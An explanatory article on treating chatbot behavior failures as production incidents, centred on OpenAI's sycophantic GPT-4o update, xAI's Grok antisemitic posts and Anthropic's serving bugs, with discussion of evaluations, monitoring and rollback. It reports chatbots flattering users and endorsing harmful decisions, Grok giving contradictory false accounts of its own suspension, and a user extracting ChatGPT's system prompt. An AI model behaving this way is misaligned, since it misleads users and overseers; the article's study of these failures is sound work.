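# How AI developers investigate chatbot behavior failures as production incidents

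## What an outage postmortem is, and how a chatbot's behavior can go wrong

A production incident is an event in which software that people already depend on stops working as it should. At companies that run large online services, engineers routinely restore the service first, then look for the cause, and then write a postmortem, a document that records what happened, why, and what the company will change. In 2025 and 2026, AI chatbot developers applied this routine to failures in which the software had not crashed but the model told people things it shouldn't have. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, because the new version flattered its users. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published explanations after its chatbot Grok praised Hitler.

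Engineers developed the outage postmortem for machines that either answer a request or fail to. How far it applies to a chatbot's behavior depends on what engineers do at each step and on where that behavior comes from.

### How engineers handle an outage

The best-known public account of the procedure is Google's *Site Reliability Engineering*, a handbook by the engineers who keep the company's services running. The first edition covers the procedure over several chapters and includes an invented example, *Example Postmortem*, that shows the steps in order. In it, someone discovers a new Shakespeare sonnet, traffic to a Shakespeare search engine rises 88-fold, and the servers start to fail at 14:54. The handbook now also has a completely rewritten second edition.

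Monitoring software detects the outage in one minute and pages the engineer on duty because many requests are returning HTTP 500, the standard code for an internal server error. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* recommends watching four quantities above all: how long requests take, how many arrive, how many fail, and how close the system is to full capacity. An abnormal reading on any of them is a reason to page an engineer.

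The next step is containment. In the sample postmortem, the engineers sacrifice one cluster of machines by sending all traffic to it, so that they can add capacity to the others. The outage ends at 16:00, after 66 minutes, and the team closes the incident at 16:30, once the service has run normally for half an hour. Google's *Effective Troubleshooting* says that in a major outage, engineers should ignore the instinct to look for the root cause and first make the system work as well as it can, just as a pilot in an emergency has to fly the airplane before working out what broke. They should save logs and other evidence as they go. If the trouble follows a new release, Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* advises engineers to "roll back first and diagnose afterward", which means restoring the previous version before they know what is wrong with the new one.

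Engineers look for the cause by listing what could explain the symptoms, then checking each possibility against the logs or changing the system in a controlled way and watching the result. Google suggests starting with the most recent change, since a working system tends to keep working until something disturbs it. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* supports this advice. In a sample of thousands of postmortems from 2010 to 2017, new program versions triggered 37% of outages and new configurations another 31%, about two-thirds in total. Proving the cause is harder. The best proof is to reproduce the failure at will, which is often impossible in a live system, and the failure may result from a combination of conditions that are harmless on their own.

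In the Shakespeare example, each search for a word that Shakespeare never used leaked a little of a server resource. The leak was too small to notice on a normal day, but it caused an outage when many people searched for one such word. Google defines a root cause as a defect that, if repaired, gives confidence that the event will not happen again in the same way, and allows an incident to have several. A common refinement is to reserve "root cause" for the change or condition that an investigation names as the origin, and to list separately the contributing factors, which made the incident possible or worse but did not produce it alone. By this distinction, the leak is the root cause, and the team's admitted lack of practice with cascading failures is a contributing factor.

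The specimen lists nine corrective actions after the causes, each with a named owner and a type such as "prevent" or "mitigate", and most with a number in the bug-tracking system. Only three are done at the time of writing, but the document's status is "complete", so a postmortem is finished when the company has promised the repairs and assigned them to people. Senior engineers then review the draft, asking among other things whether the root cause goes deep enough, and the authors circulate it inside the company and file it where others can find it. The chatbot developers, by contrast, put their postmortems on public websites, where customers and journalists read them too.

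Google's *Postmortem Culture* advises teams to decide before any incident which events will require a postmortem. The usual triggers are user-visible downtime or degradation beyond some threshold; any data loss; an intervention by the engineer on duty, such as a rollback; a repair that takes too long; and a monitoring failure, which usually means a person noticed the problem before any alarm went off. A chatbot developer that withdraws a misbehaving model because users complained has met at least two of these triggers, even if its servers were working normally.

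Part of the procedure happens before anything breaks. Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale* describes how Google releases almost every change in stages. New server software goes onto a few machines in one datacenter, then onto all the machines there, then everywhere, with a period of observation between stages. The installation tools typically reverse a change that fails its checks. Engineers call the first stage a canary, after the birds that miners carried to detect gas. In an example from Google's *Canarying Releases*, a release that fails 20% of requests receives 5% of the traffic, so the overall error rate is 1%, and the team learns the same thing about the release as if it had exposed everyone. A canary is in effect an A/B test, a trial that compares users of the new version with users of the old.

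The last element is the rule against blame. A blameless postmortem identifies what led to the incident without accusing any person or team. The people writing it assume that everyone involved meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had. Google traces the custom to healthcare and avionics, where mistakes can kill. The rule has practical benefits, because people who fear punishment hide problems, and a company can change its systems more easily than its staff. At a Google company meeting in 2014, an engineer described how his release had taken down a critical service and how he had reversed it within four minutes. He received two bonuses and applause from an audience that included Google's founders. Good faith is easy to assume when the failure is a crash, since nobody at the company wanted one.

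### Where a chatbot's behavior comes from

A chatbot is a language model with ordinary software around it. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to calculate how probable each possible next word is, given the text so far. The serving software picks a word at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. The same question can therefore get different answers. Because the model's behavior comes from its weights, an engineer investigating why it flatters people will not find a line of code that causes this.

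Developers set the weights in stages. In pre-training, they adjust them so that the model predicts the next word across an enormous collection of text. The resulting base model can continue almost any document in almost any voice. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's longer account of the GPT-4o episode, describes the later stages. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the base model on ideal answers written by people or existing models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers to a set of prompts, and reward signals score each answer. The training program then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely and low-scoring kinds less likely. OpenAI's signals cover, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, the company's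 published description of how its models should behave.

The relative weight of the signals matters as much as the signals themselves. In the simplest arrangement the total reward for an answer is a weighted sum,

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ,

where each r is the score from one signal and each w is the importance that the developer gives it. Suppose there are only two signals, correctness and user approval. A candid answer scores 0.9 on correctness and 0.4 on approval; a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2 the candid answer wins, by 0.80 to 0.66. With equal weights the flattering answer wins, by 0.75 to 0.65, and training will push the model toward flattery. Both signals are measuring what they should in this invented case, and the training program runs without an error. Real reward signals are more numerous and OpenAI does not give its formula, but the example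 shows how conduct can deteriorate with no broken part for an engineer to find.

Two further layers act on the finished model. The system prompt is a standing set of plain-language instructions that the model processes before the user's message. It may set a tone, forbid a topic or specify which sources to trust. The product layer is everything else around the model, such as search, caching, default settings and the memory that carries facts about a user between conversations. Either layer can change how a chatbot behaves without changing the model's weights.

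Developers can change some layers much faster than others. A new system prompt can take effect within minutes of being written. OpenAI pushed prompt changes late on the same Sunday it concluded that the GPT-4o update was misbehaving. Settings in the product layer are often about as quick to change. Restoring an earlier model takes longer, around 24 hours in that case, because the company had to keep a very large service stable during the switch. Retraining is slower still. OpenAI does not say how long a round of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning takes, but it made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in roughly the model's first year, about one every ten weeks, and each combined many adjustments that it had first tested separately. A fair guess is therefore that a careful repair through training takes weeks, and repeating pre-training would take longer. The quickest remedy may be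 in a different layer from the fault, as when a new line in the prompt suppresses a habit that training produced but leaves it in the weights.

### What makes a change a regression

In ordinary software, a regression is a fault that a change introduces into something that used to work. A behavioral regression is a change that makes a deployed model behave worse than before by some stated standard, while the service keeps running.

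To show that a regression has occurred, an investigator needs both an earlier version to compare with and a standard of good behavior. Suppose a developer gives the same thousand amateur poems to the old and new versions of a model, and the old one praises 300 of them while the new one praises 500. The comparison shows that the model's behavior has changed, but not whether the new version is too flattering or the old one was needlessly harsh. To judge that, someone must have specified how much praise is right, or at least what praise should depend on. A standard without an earlier version is also not enough. A model that has flattered people since its release breaks a rule against flattery, but it has not regressed, and the developer has no earlier version to go back to.

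Software engineers face a milder form of this problem. Google says in its advice on canaries that what counts as a problem "isn't always objective". A failed request is clearly bad, but one that takes 10% longer may or may not be. The team has to define acceptable behavior for every quantity it watches. A definition that is too strict will reject good releases, and one that is too loose will let bad ones through. Google also recommends setting absolute targets in addition to comparing the old and new versions, because the two may share equipment and get worse together. For a chatbot, the nearest thing to an absolute target is a document like the Model Spec, which discourages sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth or the user's interest. Someone still has to turn that written rule into a test and choose the score at which a release fails.

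### Four conditions that the procedure relies on

The postmortem procedure depends on four things that engineers usually have in an outage: a measurable signal of failure, an identifiable start time, an earlier state known to be good, and agreement on what counts as working. Any of these may be missing when a chatbot's behavior goes wrong.

The most obvious difficulty is detecting the failure. Google Cloud describes the best case for a bad release as one in which mishandled requests produce visible errors, because monitoring can count them. Google also describes a harder case in a chapter on monitoring, in which the server returns a success code with the wrong content and only an end-to-end test can reveal the problem. Every flattering or hateful answer from a chatbot is a failure of this kind. In the same chapter, Google tells engineers almost never to trigger an alert merely because "something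 seems a bit weird", since frequent false alarms teach people to ignore the pager. This is sound advice for a database, but a tester's vague feeling that a chatbot has become odd may be the earliest evidence of a failure.

Engineers can connect a failure with its cause by finding out when it began. They compare a graph of error rates with the times of recent deployments and look for a sudden change. A model's manner may instead shift gradually with each update, or the shift may be months old before enough users compare their experiences. Even for ordinary software, Google distrusts simple before-and-after comparisons because many other things change over time, such as how people use a service on weekends.

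Rollback only works if the earlier version didn't have the same problem. A program that served requests without errors last week will probably do so again. But the evidence for an older model is often just that fewer people complained about it. This is weaker evidence, because the older model may have had the same tendency to a smaller degree.

Operations teams agree in advance, in numbers, on what counts as a working service. A service with an availability target of 99.99% has what Google calls an error budget of 0.01%, and when it has used up that budget, its developers must hold back new features until reliability recovers. The people who want to launch and the people who want stability can argue from the same number. There is no such number for a chatbot's candor or tact, and users disagree about both. A reply that one person finds warm will seem fawning to another, and some people prefer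 fawning replies.

An incident in August and September 2025 at Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, fits the procedure well. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes several weeks of degraded answers to three bugs in the infrastructure that serves the models. One of them, from August 5, sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of that model's requests until a routine change in load balancing on August 29 made it worse, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16%. Another bug put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, and a compiler fault sometimes removed the most probable next word from consideration. Anthropic could date each onset almost to the day (it gives both August 25 and August 26 for the change that exposed the compiler fault). It corrected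 the routing and rolled back the other two changes, and nobody would dispute that stray Thai script in an English answer is a defect. But Anthropic lacked the failure signal, because its evaluations did not show the degradation that users were reporting. This was partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and partly, the company admits, because it relied too heavily on noisy tests. Users had begun to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first tell their complaints from the usual background, and its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could inspect. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public log of the incident, credits detailed reports from the community with helping the company identify and isolate the bugs.

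## Why tests and monitoring did not catch GPT-4o's sycophancy

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on Friday, April 25, 2025, and by Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The update had already gone through all four kinds of pre-launch check at OpenAI: offline evaluations, hands-on testing by experts, safety evaluations and small A/B tests. OpenAI acknowledged in its May 2 postmortem that only some of the experts had sensed anything wrong.

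### What the four checks measured

An offline evaluation tests a model on a fixed set of prompts. OpenAI's offline evaluations cover mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and the company uses the scores to estimate how useful people will find the model. The April update generally scored well, including on the evaluations that tested behavior. The scores may have been accurate, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on releases tracked sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

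This gap existed even though OpenAI knew about the problem. Its Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, and its staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, notes that Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022. OpenAI was still developing its own evaluation when it launched the update.

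The hands-on tests, which OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks", are meant to catch what the automated tests miss. Experienced model designers who know the Model Spec well talk to the new model and judge whether its answers feel helpful and respectful. Some reported that the April update felt slightly off. According to OpenAI, the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

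Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a more specific warning than OpenAI does. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, called Model Behavior, said the candidate felt off because it was too eager to prolong conversations and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. This account conflicts with OpenAI's unless the channel was part of the general discussion that OpenAI acknowledges and the word "sycophancy" never appeared in the formal test results. In both accounts the warning was an impression without a score, and OpenAI's review process had no formal rule for when an impression should stop a launch.

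Safety evaluations could stop a release. They dealt mostly with direct harm by a malicious user, but also covered the model's answers to high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide or health. OpenAI also tests whether its most advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and has people try to make them produce harmful outputs. OpenAI doesn't report separate safety results for the April update, but it says it runs these checks before an A/B test. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the candidates that reached A/B testing were those that scored highest on intelligence and safety.

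Sycophancy could pass these evaluations because they mostly tested whether the model refused harmful requests. A person who asks whether his business plan is brilliant has made a harmless request that the model should answer, and the person at risk is the one asking. OpenAI was extending its tests to hallucination (confident false statements) and deception, which are closer to flattery, but it had used those tests more to track its overall progress than to block a release.

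In the A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between side-by-side answers, and patterns of use. The users seemed to like it. Four employees told the Times that this version, known internally as HH, stood out among the handful tested because people preferred its answers and were more likely to come back every day. Of the four checks, only this one detected the effect of the flattery, which appeared in the results as an improvement. Because OpenAI had trained the update partly on thumbs-up ratings, the test also measured something close to what the model had been trained to maximize. OpenAI gave these results more weight than the testers' unease and launched the update.

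### Why user approval cannot serve as the alarm

In a canary release of ordinary software, every failed request pushes the error count up. Approval ratings can move in the wrong direction, as an illustrative calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 95% of conversations are ordinary, and that users prefer the new model in 55% of them. In the other 5% the user is wrong about something important, and there the user prefers the new, more agreeable model 70% of the time. The overall preference for the new model is

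0.95 × 0.55 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.5225 + 0.0350 = 0.5575,

or 55.75%. The conversations in which the model does harm have raised its score by three-quarters of a point over the 55% it earned elsewhere.

Even if all of these users had seen through the flattery and preferred the old model, the new one would still have won overall with 52.25%, because their conversations made up only 5% of the total. Breaking the results down by type of conversation would keep the other 95% from hiding these users' preferences, but it wouldn't reveal the problem if they preferred the flattery. The company would see 70% approval in the conversations where the model was misleading people, and that would look like the best result of the test.

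Experiments support the assumption that people prefer the agreeable answer when they are in the wrong. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a personal dispute in which readers of an online forum had judged them at fault, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. The researchers instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified.

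Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. In the live chat, they also said they were 13% more likely to use the sycophantic model again for similar questions. These two measures are similar to the side-by-side preferences and usage patterns in OpenAI's A/B test. A company that chose between the two chatbots by user approval would have picked the sycophantic one, which gave worse advice. People who had chatted with it were 25% more convinced that they had been in the right and 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship.

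The experiment exaggerates the choice a developer faces. One chatbot always sided with the user and the other always sided against the user, with no neutral version, whereas two successive versions of GPT-4o differed much less. Participants also reported what they intended to do, and nobody checked whether they came back. The experiment therefore supports the direction of the effect in the worked example but provides little evidence of its size.

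People also have trouble recognizing flattery directed at them. In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that participants called the sycophantic model "objective" or "fair" about as often as they did the other model. This is a reasonable mistake for someone who sees only one conversation, since the praise might be deserved. Someone would have to compare many people's conversations to see that the model praises good and bad ideas alike.

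The ratings are even less informative because a thumbs-up records how someone feels just after reading an answer, before acting on the advice. OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time.

A/B tests can still be useful if the developer measures something other than approval. For example, graders who are not the users could judge whether the praise in a sample of conversations from each group was warranted. OpenAI similarly conceded that its A/B tests "didn't have the right signals" to show how sycophantic the model was.

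### Harms too rare to appear in a test

Some harms from an agreeable chatbot are rare, such as encouraging a delusion in someone who is already unwell, so a small test may contain no such case even if the model is dangerous. If these cases occur independently in a fraction p of conversations, the chance of seeing none in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and that value of p is the 95% upper bound on the rate. A test of 1,000 conversations that finds no cases therefore shows only that the rate is probably below 0.3%.

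A small test can miss a problem that affects hundreds of thousands of people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's safety team analyzed a sample of conversations after the release of GPT-5 in August 2025 and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, a figure the company published later that year. With 800 million weekly users, that is 560,000 people. A test that found no cases would need about 4,300 people to rule out an event that affects 0.07% of users, and a test with 1,000 people would miss such an event about half the time. The figure describes users' condition under a later model, so it doesn't measure how often GPT-4o harmed anyone.

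The 3/n rule also assumes that every case would be noticed. If the monitoring catches only a fraction s of cases, the bound becomes 3/(s × n). Finding no cases in 3,000 conversations puts the rate below 0.1% if detection is perfect, but only below 1% if reviewers or software would catch one case in ten. If nobody is looking for such cases, s is zero and there is no bound, however many conversations the test includes.

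OpenAI's investigators searched ChatGPT conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report. A thumbs-down button is a poor substitute for such searches, because a person whose delusion the chatbot is reinforcing has little reason to press it. The assumption that conversations are independent is also doubtful. Some of the worst cases in the Times investigation involved people who returned daily for many hours, and a short trial would probably end before such a pattern developed.

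### How OpenAI found out after launch

The release started on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone the next day. OpenAI says it then monitored early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, for two days, and that by Sunday it was clear the model's behavior wasn't meeting expectations. Detection took about three days from the start of the release, compared with one minute in Google's fictional outage. OpenAI doesn't say which signal led it to that conclusion or whether thumbs-up ratings fell after launch. If the ratings stayed as high as they had been in the A/B test, the company must have learned of the failure from something other than its usual metrics.

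OpenAI most likely learned of the problem from public complaints. Over that weekend, people filled Reddit and X with screenshots. VentureBeat (2025) describes one in which ChatGPT praised a joke business idea, selling excrement on a stick, as genius and suggested investing $30,000 in it. In another, it praised the clarity and self-trust of a user who was pretending to have paranoid delusions. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) mentions a screenshot in which the chatbot appeared to say it was proud of someone for deciding to stop taking medication. On Sunday, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman acknowledged on X that recent updates had made the model too sycophantic.

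Many of these users were testing the model or making fun of it. They knew the business idea was bad and the delusions were fake, so they could see that the answers were wrong. Someone who sincerely believed in his own bad idea couldn't see this, and he would have been more likely to press thumbs-up than to post a complaint. The shared screenshots also showed the chatbot telling a great many people that they were brilliant, which no one could see from a single conversation.

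This kind of alarm depends on the flattery being obvious. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, argued that people were talking about sycophancy only because GPT-4o was so bad at it, and that later systems' flattery would be harder to detect. By that reasoning, a more tactful version of the same update might have stayed in place for months. Even the version that was released did not bother everyone. Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behavior, said after the rollback that some users had enjoyed its outgoing personality, particularly for brainstorming.

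The complaints also began before the April 25 update. Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT’s ‘Annoying’ Personality Is About to Change, According to CEO Sam Altman* (2025) quotes a user who, on April 18, called ChatGPT the biggest suck-up he had ever met. eWeek describes Reddit threads, with thousands of upvotes, about the chatbot's relentless positivity and links them to the March 27 version. Also in March, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of strange emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, and Altman asked colleagues to look into it. An engineer who looked for a sudden jump in complaints on April 25 would have found one, but the level was already high.

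It is hard to tell new complaints from the usual ones. Anthropic had this problem in August 2025 and again in 2026, when complaints about its programming tool Claude Code at first looked like normal variation. Some odd habits are easier to monitor because developers can count a particular word, such as "goblin" in the metaphors that OpenAI investigated in 2026. No word or phrase reliably identifies flattery, since even "great idea" is sometimes the correct answer.

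### Whether a sycophancy test would have caught the update

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, asks in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now* what sycophancy tests would have shown if the company had run them. He thinks it should have had such tests. OpenAI's postmortem gives no sycophancy score for the withdrawn version or the one before it, so the answer depends on what the published tests measure and how small a difference between two models they can detect.

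The older tests measure agreement with explicit claims. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses two of them. One, from Perez and colleagues, measures how often a model mirrors the user's stated opinion. The other, SycEval, challenges a model's correct answers in four escalating steps, from a simple contradiction to a rebuttal with a citation. The score is the share of correct answers that the model abandons. SYCON Bench, according to the literature review in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), measures how quickly and how often a model changes its position under sustained pressure.

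The April update could have scored well on all of these tests. Its most obvious fault was praising users and their plans, and a model can do that even if it sticks to the correct boiling point of water when a user disputes it. Cheng and colleagues call this kind of behavior social sycophancy, which means affirming the user's actions, perspective or self-image. In their example, a user writes, "I think I did something wrong", and the model replies that he did what was right for him. The reply disagrees with the user's statement but still tells him what he hoped to hear.

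Two studies measure sycophancy by comparing models with people. *ELEPHANT* (2025), which appeared in the month after the update, tested eight models and found that they offered emotional validation in 76% of cases. When users of a Reddit forum had judged a poster to be at fault, the models cleared the poster 42% of the time on average, with rates ranging from 18% to 65% across models. Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 posts from the same forum and 6,560 statements about harmful actions such as forging a signature. The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They sided with the poster in 51% of the forum posts and endorsed 47% of the harmful actions on which they took a clear position.

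This type of test can detect a substantial change. With 2,000 posts and a rate near 50%, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about three percentage points between two versions. A ten-point jump would be unmistakable, and models can differ by much more, as the range from 18% to 65% shows. If the April update endorsed bad plans as readily as the screenshots suggest, testing it on the set of harmful actions would very probably have revealed the problem.

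The test using forum posts might have missed GPT-4o's sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues explain in the preprint that they made each model answer this part with only a verdict, at fault or not at fault. An update that added extravagant praise but left the verdicts unchanged would get the same score as its predecessor. For the other prompts, they had a second language model grade each full answer. It agreed well with human graders on whether an answer clearly endorsed the user's action, but it did not reliably distinguish implicit endorsement from neutrality, so the main results exclude both kinds of answer. For the advice questions, this reduced the sample from 3,027 to a median of 885 answers per model. The tests could easily have missed both an effusive tone and silent acceptance of a bad premise.

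Where a test runs also matters. Cheng and colleagues tested GPT-4o through its API, which other companies' software uses to access the model. ChatGPT adds OpenAI's system prompt, memory and other features to the same model, and OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) tests models through both routes with the same 1,000 forum posts and 1,000 matched pairs of prompts and, as its title indicates, finds a difference. Developers should therefore test the product itself, with these features in place, to learn how it behaves.

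Even an accurate score needs a threshold, which is difficult to choose given the state of GPT-4o before April. Cheng and colleagues tested a version from November 2024, months before the scandal, and the high average rates in their study include it. A rule that no model may side with the author in more than 20% of these posts, for example, would have blocked the April update along with most of the models on the market. A rule that no update may be noticeably worse than the last would miss a gradual decline. Three points is roughly the smallest change that a test with 2,000 posts can distinguish from chance, so five successive updates could each add three points and pass, leaving the model 15 points more sycophantic. Google's advice to combine absolute targets with comparisons applies here too, though a comparison with a fixed older version would also expose the drift.

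A model can also pass a one-sided test by becoming cold. *FIGS* (2026) therefore uses conversations of several turns to measure both whether a model gives in when it shouldn't and whether it withholds validation that the user deserves. Each model faces about 390 conversations of the first kind and 110 of the second. Under ordinary prompting, Gemini 3.8 Flash had 81 severe sycophancy failures and GPT-5.6 Sol had 50, against 12 for GPT-6 Astra. For every model the most common failure was giving way to pressure. Instructions against sycophancy reduced these failures but made all the models worse at giving deserved support. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate on that measure rose from 0.9% to 25.5%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 5.5% to 41.8%. If OpenAI had held back the April update and relied only on a sycophancy score to correct its flattery, it could have shipped a model that scored better but was too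 cold.

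## Containing the failure: prompt patches, rollbacks and shutdowns

OpenAI contained the GPT-4o update in two steps. Late on Sunday, April 27, 2025, three days after the rollout began, it changed ChatGPT's system prompt to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began replacing the model with the previous version, which took around 24 hours. Free users got the older model overnight, and paying users were due to get it later on Tuesday, April 29, according to a post by Altman reported by The Decoder (2025). Some paying users may therefore have had the flattering model for about five days, the last day or two with the new prompt.

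This order follows Google's advice to contain a failure before looking for its cause. OpenAI says the prompt was meant to mitigate much of the negative impact, but gives no measurement of how much it helped. Free users were rolled back first, so for some hours they had the old model while paying users still had the new one, like a canary release in reverse. OpenAI doesn't mention comparing the two groups, and the comparison would have been imperfect because paying users probably use ChatGPT differently.

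A rollback is an easier decision when software detects the problem. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a new version of another model, o4-mini, less than a week after deploying it. The company had meant to improve the length of the model's answers, but its automated monitoring detected an increase in content flags, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

### Why a helpful patch does not identify the cause

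OpenAI did not publish ChatGPT's system prompt, but a user known as Elder Plinius had tricked the chatbot into printing it both before and after the Sunday patch. The software developer Simon Willison compared the two versions in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (2025). The old prompt told the model to adapt to the user's tone and included the words "Try to match the user's vibe". The new one dropped that passage and told the model to be warm but honest, to be direct, and to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

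Willison first described the old text as the prompt that caused the sycophancy, but later added a correction saying OpenAI had confirmed that the line about matching the user's mood was not the cause and that the new prompt was a temporary workaround during the rollback. His first reading was reasonable, since such an instruction sounds likely to produce agreement, and OpenAI's Aidan McLaughlin had just written that the company had launched with a system message that had unintended effects and had since "found an antidote". Other observers reported that the line had been in the prompt for much longer.

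The patch had removed one instruction and added another, so any improvement could have come entirely from the new instruction, which would restrain flattery whatever its cause. To separate the two changes, an engineer would run an ablation, removing one component to see whether the effect disappears. Here, the engineer would delete the old line without adding the new one, then give the model the same test questions again.

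The dates allow a rougher version of this test. If the observers were right about the age of the line, users had the March model with that line until April 24, and then the April model with the same line until Sunday night. Complaints jumped when the model changed, so the line alone cannot explain the jump. It could still have contributed, because a model whose training made it more sycophantic may match the user's tone more closely than its predecessor did when instructed to. Testing both models with and without the line would show whether the line contributed.

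Even a well-chosen prompt may not be enough to contain a failure. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, suggested during the rollback that a developer cannot simply use a prompt to turn off sycophancy that fine-tuning has produced. OpenAI later traced the problem to training, and its decision to replace the model suggests that it did not trust the prompt to control the behavior for long.

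A patch may also change a chatbot's tone more than its advice. Fortune (2026) reports that Cinoo Lee, who worked on the experiments on sycophantic advice described earlier, told reporters that tone had no bearing on the results. The researchers had varied the tone while keeping the content the same. A patched model that calmly endorses a bad plan might therefore do as much harm as an effusive one, so a patch should be tested on whether the model still endorses such plans.

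### Deleting Grok's posts and turning off its replies

xAI took blunter measures in July 2025. On Tuesday, July 8, Grok praised Hitler and made other antisemitic remarks in public posts on X, Musk's social network. xAI deleted posts and restricted the chatbot to answering with images instead of text, as PinkNews' *Musk's AI firm forced to delete chatbot posts after Grok rebrands itself* (2025) describes. By that evening in the United States, the company had announced on Grok's account that it was removing the posts and had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025). The wording suggests a filter that checks each reply before publication, but xAI's statement did not describe how it worked.

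Blocking all text stops hateful replies that a filter would miss, but it also stops every harmless reply. xAI could accept this because Grok's public replies were one feature of a social network that kept running without them. If OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from producing text in April 2025, it would have caused an outage for the about 500 million people who were using it each week.

Deleting Grok's posts was part of containing the harm, because a post on X keeps reaching new readers, whereas a ChatGPT answer appears on one person's screen unless that person shares it. But the posts were also evidence, and PolitiFact later had to rely on screenshots of deleted posts to describe what Grok had written. People save screenshots of whatever shocks them most, so screenshots can't show how many hateful posts there were or what share of Grok's replies were hateful. A screenshot may also leave out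 the conversation that led to the post.

That context mattered when xAI explained the incident. The company apologized on Saturday and said that an update had made Grok mirror extremist content from users for 16 hours, JNS reports. One account on X had claimed that Grok was praising Hitler unprompted. Semafor's *Elon Musk's xAI deletes antisemitic Grok posts* (2025) describes a case that fits xAI's explanation better: someone asked Grok to respond to a user who was apparently celebrating the deaths of white children in the Texas floods. With all the posts, an outsider could check how often Grok wrote such things to people who had said nothing extreme. xAI may have kept copies and done this itself, but nobody outside the company can repeat that check from a handful of screenshots. Hiding the posts from the public and giving independent researchers an archive would have contained the harm just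 as well.

Investigators should not treat a chatbot's account of its own failure as a log entry, because a chatbot produces a plausible explanation whether or not it has access to the facts. When users asked why Grok's posts were disappearing, it replied that "the higher-ups at xAI" must have deleted them after a backlash, according to Information Age. That was about right, but a month later, when X briefly suspended Grok's account, its explanations contradicted one another. In one message, Grok said that the suspension had never happened and that a screenshot of it was fake. NDTV's *Elon Musk's Grok Account Briefly Suspended On X* reports that in other messages it blamed a rule against hateful conduct or its own statements about Gaza. Musk called the suspension "just a dumb error" and said that Grok did not know the reason for it, according to The Daily Beast.

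### Whether GPT-4o had a known good state

Engineers can restore some parts of a chatbot exactly to an earlier state. In January 2026, OpenAI reduced how long GPT-5.2 spent working on an answer at two settings and accidentally reduced a third. It restored the third setting to its previous value on February 4, 25 days later. The company had never intended to change that value, so nobody had to debate whether it was good.

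GPT-4o was a harder case because complaints about the March 27 version had begun before the April update. The problem may have been older still. *ChatGPT's Flattery Problem* (Crouse, 2025), which reported on those complaints on April 22, notes that members of OpenAI's model behavior team told The Verge in February that they wanted to get rid of "empty praise" and make ChatGPT less of a people pleaser.

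OpenAI's postmortem identifies the restored version only as the previous one. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI returned to the late-March version, known internally as GG, while *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, names a version from November 20, 2024. The March version is much more likely, because OpenAI's release notes describe the rollback as reverting "the most recent update" and list updates to GPT-4o on January 29 and March 27 before the one in April. Going back to November would have undone all three. The conflict may come from OpenAI's naming. In March, the company released the new version to outside programmers as "chatgpt-4o-latest" and promised a version with a fixed date later, so the November model may have been the latest one with a date in its name.

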